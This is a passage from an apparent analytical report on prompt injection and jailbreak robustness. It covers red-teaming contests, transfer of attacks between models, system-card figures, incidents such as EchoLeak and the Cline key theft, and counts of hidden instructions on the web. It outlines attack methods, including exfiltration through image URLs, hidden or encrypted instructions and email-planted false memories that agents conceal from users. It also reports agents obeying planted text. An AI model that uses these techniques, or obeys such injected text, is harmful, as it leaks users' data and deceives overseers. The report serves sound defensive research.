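Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main contest and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. They made an average of about 324 attempts per scenario on Opus 4.5. If every attempt had been independent with a 0.5 per cent chance of success, they would have broken it in about 30 scenarios. Participants may have concentrated on some scenarios more than others, but the gap between 30 and 13 also suggests that the model's weaknesses were uneven. A company that used the model for one of those 13 tasks would have little reason to be reassured by the low average success rate of attacks.

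Attacks on tool use succeeded most often, in 4.82 per cent of attempts, compared with 3.13 per cent for computer use and 2.51 per cent for coding. The coding scenarios used realistic transcripts, which may have looked more like the models' safety training. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but with only 13 models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 per cent against Kimi K2. A developer's training methods probably affect a model's resistance to attack more than the model's general ability does.

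The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sponsored the contest along with several AI companies, including some whose models were targets. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder to favour or single out one company's model. But they switched off extended reasoning for most models, so the results may not apply to the settings customers use.

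Gray Swan and its co-authors describe the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would rarely know as much. But the bound depends on who took part. The prizes totalled $40,000, and someone who expected to steal more than that could justify spending longer looking for an attack.

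Gray Swan now holds the contest regularly, with further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, the company that develops Beam, is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for injections against agents as customers use them. Testing agents in that form should answer some of the doubts about artificial scenarios and settings.

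### How far attacks transferred

After the contest, the researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53 per cent on Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates are higher than those in the contest because every attack had already worked at least once.

How well an attack transferred to other models depended heavily on which model it came from. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will get a misleadingly good result. An attacker does best by breaking the most resistant model available and then trying the same text on others.

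Some attacks were also very general. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, several models might have looked noticeably safer. This is a weakness of competitions as measurements, since a few skilled people can account for much of the result.

In the transfer test, the attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is probably more robust, but the comparison favours it because the collection included attacks that participants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest.

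### Reading a paper about a defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The papers that introduced most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates.

A low attack success rate in a defence paper may reflect weak attacks more than a strong defence. The 12 defences included circuit breakers, Meta-SecAlign, the Spotlighting markers, Sandwiching and the PIGuard detector. For example, PIGuard's low rate in PIPETTE's comparison shows that it recognises five fixed attacks, but not that it would stop someone trying to get past it.

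How much a test shows depends on whether the testers knew how the defence worked, whether they changed their attacks after failing, and how many attempts and how much computing power they had. If they only ran an old list of attacks, the reported attack success rate is best read as a minimum. Even a thorough test can't prove that a defence is secure, only that capable people tried hard to break it and failed.

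It also matters whether people took part, because a defence can survive an automated attack and still have weaknesses that people can find. On a subset of the defences and scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time. This compares one program with a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program.

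High attack success rates also need checking. Researchers often use a classifier to decide whether an answer is harmful, and an attack can fool it without producing a harmful answer. Nasr's team therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

The 12 defences may still be useful, and the team says that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much effort each defence adds. A company deciding whether to pay for such a defence needs to know how much more time or money an attacker would need to get past it.

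### Expert time and outside testing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how many hours of expert work it takes to jailbreak a model. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they examined, but the work had become much slower. For questions about biological misuse, one model took about 10 minutes to break, while another released six months later took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

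Seven hours of expert work would deter a curious user, but not an organised group. Once one person publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. The comparison also covers only two models, in a field where developers have put particular effort into safeguards, so it doesn't show that getting a model to produce, say, political disinformation has become 40 times harder.

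The time needed to find a jailbreak is still a more useful measure than a success rate for many decisions. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find and the developer can detect and block it within an hour, attackers have to keep searching for new ones. If the developer takes a month, attackers can use the jailbreak throughout that time, so the seven hours hardly matter.

Outside testers can also find faults before release if they can switch off some of a system's protections. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for about three weeks before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early variant with the safeguard classifiers turned off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, whereas earlier OpenAI models tested in this way had refused them. OpenAI then supplied an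 updated variant that refused every request in the test.

All the variants with full safeguards refused the requests throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. Anyone who got past the classifiers would have faced little resistance from the model itself. Testing each layer separately shows whether a system has several defences or depends on one.

### Figures in system cards

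Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two tests of indirect injection. (The current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.)

| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | What the percentage measures |
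|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests | Gray Swan, in collaboration with OpenAI | 27.0% | 8.5% | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios |
| Attacks by GPT-Red, an automated attacker | OpenAI | 3.77% | 0.21% | Share of attempts that succeed |

GPT-6 Astra's 8.5 per cent matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the earlier contest, but the two figures measure very different things. Gemini's is the success rate for a single attempt. If its attempts had been independent and its scenarios equally vulnerable, at least one of 15 attempts would have succeeded about 74 per cent of the time. People also wrote new attacks during the contest, while the benchmark reused attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

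Both tests suggest a real improvement, but each has a weakness. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train Astra as well as to test it, so the drop from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent partly shows that Astra had learned to resist this particular attacker. The Gray Swan test is more independent, but after its earlier contest Gray Swan gave companies the successful attacks on their own models. If it did the same in 2026, OpenAI could have trained Astra on some of the attacks in the benchmark.

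TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also gives a figure for direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Only about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, so its indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often. TechRepublic notes that the probability of a breach in real use depends on how often anyone attacks, as well as on these success rates. Even at Astra's rate of 0.21 per cent, 1,000 independent attacks as effective as GPT-Red's would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

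OpenAI tested jailbreak resistance with a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Astra refused more of them than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but this comparison can exaggerate progress. The prompts came from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker it had not used in training, to check whether Astra's resistance extended to unfamiliar attacks.

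OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several messages. A model passed only if it resisted every attempt within a given budget, which is the right standard when an attacker needs only one harmful answer. Astra did better than earlier models. All the system card's jailbreak tests ran without the classifiers that protect the public product, whereas Gray Swan's injection test used a version of Astra with its safeguards on. The two sets of results therefore shouldn't be combined into one ranking of threats.

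Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, are also encouraging. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate at the time on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. OpenAI published Astra's result three months later, and Gray Swan keeps collecting new attacks, so the two results don't show which company's model is more robust. A fair comparison would use the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards for both.

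Digital Applied (2026), an agency that analysed Anthropic's system card, gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent for adaptive injections against Fable 5 in coding, compared with 2.09 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41 per cent is the share of attempts that worked, 200 independent attempts on one scenario would have about a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, the model resisted all 200 attempts in more than 99 per cent of scenarios.

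Developers also assess outsiders' claims to have broken their models. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic examined examples from a researcher who said he had jailbroken Fable 5, and concluded that the model had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic may well be right, since many supposed jailbreaks yield nothing useful, but it has an interest in the outcome. An independent judge with access to the same records would be more convincing.

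## Incidents and measurements in deployed systems

Evidence about attacks on AI products in public use is less orderly than red-teaming results, which usually include the number of attempts. Some of it documents harm by real attackers, some describes weaknesses researchers demonstrated in real products, and some counts attempts, such as web pages containing hidden instructions. News reports often confuse these kinds of evidence. After Google published a scan of web pages in April 2026, AI News (2026) reported that public pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents, but Google had searched the pages for suspicious text and had not observed any agent obeying it.

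### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and it also wrote abusive replies of its own. Microsoft withdrew the bot within a day and apologised. It blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness that its tests had missed, but gave no technical details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the offensive content Tay had learned from users and how much it had just repeated.

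### The Pravda network

Someone who wants chatbots to repeat a falsehood can also publish it on a web page, which developers may collect as training data or a chatbot with web search may fetch while answering a question. The page doesn't need hidden instructions, because the chatbot only has to treat the claim as true.

The Pravda network consists of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites are awkward to use and attract few human readers, the group suggested that they are meant for search engines and AI systems, a practice it called "LLM grooming". This is a reasonable guess about the motive, but it doesn't show whether the practice works.

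NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025. It chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked about each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claim in about 33 per cent of 450 answers, debunked it in 48 per cent and gave no real answer in 18 per cent. They linked to the network's articles in 56 answers.

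Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. When they tested four chatbots, only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The references came mainly in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers therefore blamed data voids, topics with so little good coverage that a search turns up whatever exists.

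Suppose a search tool gives a chatbot the ten pages that best match a question. If the question is about a famous battle, and 500 accurate articles and 5 false ones discuss it, the false ones may not make the top ten. If the question is about an invented scandal in a small town, the 5 false articles may be the only matches, because reporters had no real event to cover.

Much of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent probably comes from differences in the questions. NewsGuard asked only about claims the network had promoted, and a third of its prompts were written as if by a propagandist. Its figure is useful as a stress test, but ordinary users would probably see a much lower rate. Neither team tested the cause directly, which would require asking the same questions with the network's sites removed from the search results.

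The two explanations are also compatible, since a network that publishes millions of articles will be the only source on many obscure claims, whether or not it planned to be. But they suggest different remedies. If the network's volume is the problem, search tools can block its sites, at least until it registers new ones. If the main problem is missing coverage, another unreliable site could replace the blocked ones, so chatbots also need to tell users when they have found no good source.

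NewsGuard's wider audits, which cover false news claims of all kinds, show how such figures can depend on how often chatbots decline to answer. The share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later, while the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. Among the questions they did answer, the error rate rose much less, from 26 to 35 per cent.

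### Search answers and product recommendations

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked him as the world's best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim. He had created a data void by choosing a subject nobody else had written about, then filled it with his own page. He hid nothing and needed no technical skill.

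Hidden text on a web page can also override unfavourable reviews in an AI search tool's answer. In December 2024 the *Guardian* tested ChatGPT's search tool on a fake product page that included such reviews. When the page also contained hidden instructions, the tool gave an entirely positive assessment. A search tool could reduce this risk by reading only the text that a person would see, but that would not have stopped Germain, whose text was visible.

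Some businesses already plant instructions to make AI systems favour them. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a spa's website with hidden instructions for AI systems to write only favourable reviews. It also found a page impersonating a betting site, whose footer told AI systems that it was the only trusted source. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that companies were putting instructions behind buttons for summarising a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, but this count doesn't show how many assistants stored the instruction.

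Rijo describes StakeBench, a June 2026 test of two shopping agents in which indirect injections succeeded between 41.67 and 68.16 per cent of the time. In one experiment, changing only a product's image raised the share of trials in which an agent chose that product from 10 to 76.67 per cent. The agent sometimes still recommended an acceptable product, so the shopper might never notice the manipulation, and the harm fell on a competing seller who had no way to see what had happened.

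### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* found hidden instructions in 17 unpublished research papers, whose authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The authors had used white or extremely small text to tell AI systems to give a positive review or not to mention weaknesses. They were targeting reviewers who paste a paper into a chatbot instead of reading it.

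One author said the hidden instructions were a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI, which many conferences forbid. An instruction to mention an odd phrase would also catch those reviewers, without helping the author as an instruction to praise the paper does. Some authors withdrew their papers. There is no evidence that the hidden text got any of the 17 papers a better review, and a search for known phrases would miss papers with less obvious wording. Conferences can strip invisible text from submissions, but the text has no effect if reviewers read the papers themselves.

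### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. Aim Security, which discovered it, showed that an outsider could exploit it by sending an employee one email containing instructions for the assistant. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files, then put information from the files into the web address of an image. The employee's software would load the image automatically, sending the information to the attacker.

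The EchoLeak flaw became public in June 2025 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Researchers called it "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, although the attack did require the employee to use Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said no customer had been affected. The flaw has no known victims, so Rijo overstates its impact by calling it the first industrial-scale casualty of prompt injection.

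Similar weaknesses have appeared since, including one in the feature that connects ChatGPT to email and other applications, which TechRadar describes in *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Researchers at the security company Radware showed that attackers could use planted text to steal data, keep influencing the assistant and spread the attack to other people. OpenAI fixed the weakness on 16 December 2025.

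### The disclosures of July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped four pieces of research on agents that appeared within about ten days in July 2026. They concerned a browser assistant, an agent's memory, a poisoned model, and changes to connectors, which link an assistant to outside services. None identified a victim.

Claude for Chrome is a browser assistant that can read a user's email, documents and calendar. Other extensions in the same browser could start any of nine built-in tasks by imitating a mouse click, because Claude's extension didn't check whether a person had clicked. Three of the tasks read private data. Anthropic had restricted outside software to these nine tasks in May, after researchers showed that another extension could give Claude any instruction. According to The Hacker News (2026), the restriction was a real improvement because an attacker could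 still choose among the tasks but could no longer write new ones.

By default, Claude asked for approval before it read anything, but if the user had switched this off, the task ran silently. Manifold Security, which found the weakness, rated its severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with approval switched off. A single line of code that rejects imitation clicks would have closed this route. Manifold reported the problem on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying fault. The Hacker News checked the then-current version itself on 14 July and found the weakness still there.

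The fault was in the extension's ordinary code, so a better-trained model would not have helped. The attacker needed the victim to install a malicious extension, which is harder than sending an email.

An attacker can corrupt an agent's memory just by sending it an email. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, studied personal agents that keep notes about their users and check email on a schedule. They trained a language model to write emails that would make an agent store a false fact or preference, hide this from the user, and act on it in a later conversation. An attack counted as successful only if all three happened. The attacker could send only one email per case and could not see the agent's response.

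The table shows success rates over 56 test cases. In the last column, the user asked the agent to list what it had checked and what it had done.

| Agent | Checking email on a schedule | Checking email at the user's request | Same, with a request to list its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

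Simple hand-written emails that told the agent to silently save the false memory never worked on either agent. Two newer kinds of defence missed many of the trained attacker's attacks. A detector that inspected each email missed 92 per cent, and a system that audited the agent's whole record of actions missed 93 per cent on OpenClaw and 40 per cent on Claude Code.

Asking the agent what it had done worked much better on OpenClaw. The agent still stored the false memory 67.9 per cent of the time, but it nearly always revealed it when asked, so the user could delete it. This defence takes almost no effort, but it depends on someone reading the answer, so it doesn't help much with scheduled tasks, which people set up so that they don't have to watch. A program could instead show every change to memory in a separate list, without relying on the model to report it.

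The other two disclosures are weaker evidence about deployed products. In one, the researchers poisoned the model themselves, so it showed what a malicious supplier could do. The other surveyed changes to connectors, which raise the same problem as a maker editing a tool description after the user has approved it.

### Demonstrations since July

Notebookcheck reports that researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on several AI browsers in August. With Claude in Chrome, they needed only one prepared email and an ordinary request to summarise the inbox to copy the victim's Gmail, share their entire Google Drive with the attacker and take over other accounts. This worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting, so the approval step that limited Manifold's attack does not reliably protect against every attack.

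Zenity also attacked the tool that ChatGPT users use to build their own agents. Clicking a link in an email created an agent that used the victim's existing app connections and never asked for permission. According to The Decoder, the agent then received instructions from the attacker every five minutes. The victim had to be logged in, have access to the tool and have connected at least one application, such as Outlook or Slack. Many private users don't meet these conditions, but a typical office worker at a company that has adopted the product does.

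SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a web page that contained encrypted instructions. The encryption made the text meaningless to a filter, but Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, decrypted the instructions and sent the user's chats and personal data to the attacker. Ball and colleagues had proved that filters can fail in roughly this way, using a model they admitted was contrived. The attack on Grok was cruder because the page supplied the key, so a filter that decrypted the text could have read it. The researcher reported the flaw in June, and Grok was still leaking data when the news appeared in August.

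These researchers all attacked accounts they controlled. Their work shows that a product could fail under the stated conditions on the day of the test, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed first.

### Real attackers

Confirmed attacks on agents are much rarer than demonstrations, but there have been some. In July 2025 an outsider inserted instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Amazon replaced the release and said an error in the inserted code had kept it from running, so no customer lost anything.

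An attack on Cline, another coding agent, got further. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an attacker could use text in a public bug report to manipulate the AI system that sorted Cline's bug reports, and through it reach the keys for publishing new versions. Days later, someone published an unauthorised version, apparently with a key obtained this way. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. The unauthorised version installed a second, legitimate AI agent without asking, so the damage was small, but an attacker could have used the same access to deliver harmful software. Cline withdrew the version, replaced the key and removed the AI system from the process.

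In a possible third case, a poisoned code repository made a coding agent collect Amazon cloud keys and send them out in under two minutes, according to a news digest's summary of an account by the security company Mitiga (AI Agent Store, 2026). The agent was running commands without approval. The digest calls this a live incident, but its description would fit a staged demonstration equally well, so it is weak evidence of a real theft.

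Fraudsters have also targeted AI systems that review advertisements. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled a working review system. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that Zscaler, another security company, found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments.

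Criminals can now buy tools for such attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed forums for software, priced from about $150 a month, that generates emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Calendar invitations work well for this because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts, and an assistant that summarises the week will then read them.

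The tools may not work well. One sample PDF contained an instruction for the reader's agent to send all spreadsheets to an attacker, but in a part of the file that agents may never process. The advertisements show that sellers expect demand, but not that any buyer has stolen anything. As late as November, Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using these techniques widely (Underhill, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*). According to Proofpoint, deceiving people still works well, so criminals have little reason to change their methods.

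### Counting hidden instructions on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and two colleagues published the most detailed count of prompt injections on the web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Many matches came from articles about prompt injection, so the team checked the matches by hand, reviewing similar ones in groups. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems.

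These were on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one in 124,000. An agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would come across one roughly every four months. The actual rate could be higher, because agents don't open pages at random and attackers will put instructions where agents are likely to look.

The team used two search engines for internet-connected servers to find another 3,312 instructions. The table shows the main aims of all 15,387 instructions. An instruction can have more than one aim.

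| Aim | Instructions | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI system produce nonsense or very long output | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run a harmful command, such as deleting a database | 157 | 24 |
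| Steal data or reveal the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

The figure of 15,387 overstates the number of attacks because it includes many instructions from website owners who want AI companies to leave their text alone. Site owners had placed about 81 per cent of the instructions in Common Crawl. Many of the demands for nonsense may also be a protest against data collection. Counting only attempts to steal data or run harmful commands gives a total of about 170.

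The search method also affected what the team could find. They report that 99 per cent of the instructions try to replace the AI system's task, but most of their search phrases describe that kind of instruction. A careful attacker would avoid well-known phrases. The emails in Zhang and colleagues' study fooled agents by making the false memory look like ordinary, reliable information, and a phrase search might well miss a web page written in the same style. The count is best read as a minimum for the web, and it does not cover email.

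Khodayari and Acharya also tested whether the instructions work by asking 13 models, in 5,200 trials, to summarise web pages that contained them. The highest success rate was 8 per cent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent. These low rates are consistent with the collected instructions being mostly crude, copied text. The competitions and adaptive attacks described earlier give a better idea of what a determined attacker could do.

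Google searched the same archive for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, notices to keep AI systems away and a small number of attempts at theft or destruction. Most of the malicious attempts looked like experiments by individual website owners, and few used the more advanced methods researchers had published.

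Google also reported a 32 per cent rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026, but gave no totals, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. A single website can also change such a figure. In Khodayari and Acharya's data, one site had put the same instruction on 540 pages, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of all instructions. A count of separate websites would be less affected by this copying.

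Unit 42 classed 14.2 per cent of the instructions in its own records of web pages as attempts to destroy data, compared with about 1 per cent classed as attempts to run harmful commands in Khodayari and Acharya's collection. Unit 42 published no total, so the number of cases behind its percentage is unknown. It bases its severity ratings on the action requested, whether or not any agent would carry it out, so a line on a web page saying "delete your database" is rated critical.

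Unit 42's text says that 9.5 per cent of the instructions were meant to get past content moderation, but its chart shows 5.5 per cent. The 9.5 figure is probably correct, because the chart's slices add up to only 95.5 per cent.

Some vendor counts show that attacks exist but not how common they are. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports ten examples that the security company Forcepoint found on live pages, aimed at fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. Estimating how common such pages are would require the number of pages searched.

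### Why few reports are weak evidence of safety

The public learns of an attack only if the victim notices the damage, traces it to an AI system and tells someone who publishes it. Tay's posts were public, so the attack was widely known within hours. Data theft is harder to notice because the original data stays in place, and the agent that sent out a copy may still have given its user a good summary. A person who gets bad advice because an attacker planted a false memory in the model may mistake it for an ordinary model error.

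Suppose that n successful attacks take place in a year and that each has an independent chance r of becoming public. The chance that the public hears of none is

P(no reports) = (1 − r)ⁿ

If each attack has a 1 per cent chance of being reported, the chance of hearing about none of 100 attacks is 37 per cent. Someone who began the year thinking that 100 attacks and no attacks were equally likely should still put the chance of 100 attacks at 27 per cent after hearing of none. If each attack had a 10 per cent chance of being reported, the chance of hearing about none of the 100 would be less than 1 in 30,000, so an absence of reports would be strong evidence against there having been 100 attacks. Nobody has a good estimate of the reporting rate for attacks on AI agents.

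Companies also affect this rate. A developer can fix a fault on its own servers without a public notice, because customers don't need to install anything. The Hacker News found no advisory from Anthropic and no entry in the public register of software flaws for the weaknesses in Claude for Chrome. Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without the company's records.

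Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler have the opposite incentive, because they sell protection against the attacks they describe and alarming reports attract customers. This affects which examples they publish and how severe they call them, though it doesn't make the examples false. Public evidence therefore probably overstates how often criminals attempt skilled attacks of this kind and misses some successful attacks.

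Underhill recommends that companies log the sources their agents read and the tools they use. When researchers disclose a new weakness, a company with such a log can search it for agents that opened an unusual email and then contacted an unfamiliar address. Finding nothing in a complete log is much better evidence that no one exploited the weakness than receiving no complaints.

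## What organisations report and what the law requires

Researchers can also ask organisations whether anyone has attacked the AI systems they run. The answers show how organisations prepare for attacks and whether outsiders have the access that published attacks require.

### Early surveys of practitioners

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, only 3 were securing their machine learning systems against attack. The other 22 said they lacked the right tools. One security analyst thought such attacks looked futuristic and worried more about "spearphishing and malware". Some analysts assumed popular toolkits for building models were already secure.

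Ten organisations chose data poisoning as the attack that would affect them most, while only two chose adversarial examples, which researchers had studied much more. The interviewers suspected that the Tay episode had influenced these answers. The sample included no start-ups, and 22 of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health and government, so typical companies were probably even less prepared.

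Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3 per cent) said yes, but their descriptions showed that most of these cases were something else or too vague to classify:

| What the participant described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Attack on the model's inputs or training data | 5 |
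| Data breach | 6 |
| Other conventional attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Even the five cases counted as attacks on models (3.6 per cent of the sample) are uncertain. Two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the clearest case, which involved no technical skill, workers assigned by a partner company to label training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

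The researchers also asked about an attack they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it, so concern alone is weak evidence that a threat is real.

### Surveys that cover language models and agents

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) summarises a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, of 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20 per cent reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The figure a year earlier was 13 per cent, according to IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025).

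Many of these incidents were not adversarial attacks in this report's sense. The two most common causes, at 27 per cent each, were compromised software around the model, such as plug-ins, and badly configured cloud services. The rate among all organisations is presumably lower, because every organisation in the sample had already suffered some kind of breach.

Other surveys from 2026 give very different figures. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* covers a survey by a company that sells protection for agents. Enterprise DNA describes another by AvePoint, and AAP (2026) carries a press release about a third, by Economist Enterprise with support from the security company Rubrik.

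| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute for IBM | 602 breached organisations | Breach of AI models or applications | Over 20% |
| NeuralTrust | Over 160 security leaders | Breach related to an AI agent | 20% |
| AvePoint | 750 IT leaders | Breach related to an AI agent | 88.4% |
| Economist Enterprise | Over 800 people in business | Disruptive incident related to an agent | 98% |

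The gap between the NeuralTrust and AvePoint figures is too large to be due to chance, since random samples of these sizes would have margins of error of about 6 and 2 percentage points. The difference must come mainly from who answered and how they understood the question. One respondent may count only thefts by outsiders as breaches, while another also counts an agent sharing a file with the wrong colleague. None of these percentages can be used to estimate how often attackers succeed.

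Organisations may be better prepared to secure their AI systems than they were in 2020, but readiness is still low. In Kumar and colleagues' 2020 study, only 12 per cent of organisations were securing their systems. In a Cisco report covered by Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, 29 per cent said they were prepared to secure the agents they planned to use. The two questions differ too much for a precise comparison.

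### What people can and can't report

Surveys are good at measuring what respondents know directly, such as their priorities and the defences they use. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more defences if they had experienced a circumvention, expected one, or had used AI for longer. Interviews can also examine habits that benchmarks don't measure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews with software practitioners about how well they understood what agents did on their computers and how they responded to permission requests.

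People can't report attacks they never noticed, and they sometimes mistake ordinary failures for attacks. If a is the share of organisations that someone has successfully attacked, d the chance that a victim notices, and f the chance that an organisation wrongly reports an attack, then

share reporting an attack = a·d + (1 − a)·f

Suppose that attackers have succeeded against 10 per cent of organisations, that a fifth of the victims notice, and that 3 per cent of the other organisations report an attack by mistake. In a survey, 2 + 2.7 = 4.7 per cent of organisations would report an attack. This is less than half the true rate, and most of the reports would be wrong. If better monitoring then let 60 per cent of victims notice, the survey result would rise to 8.7 per cent, even though the number of attacks had not changed.

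The increase in IBM's figure from 13 to over 20 per cent could therefore reflect more attacks, wider use of AI or better detection. Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* reports that 8 per cent of organisations in the 2025 study were unsure whether anyone had compromised their AI systems.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

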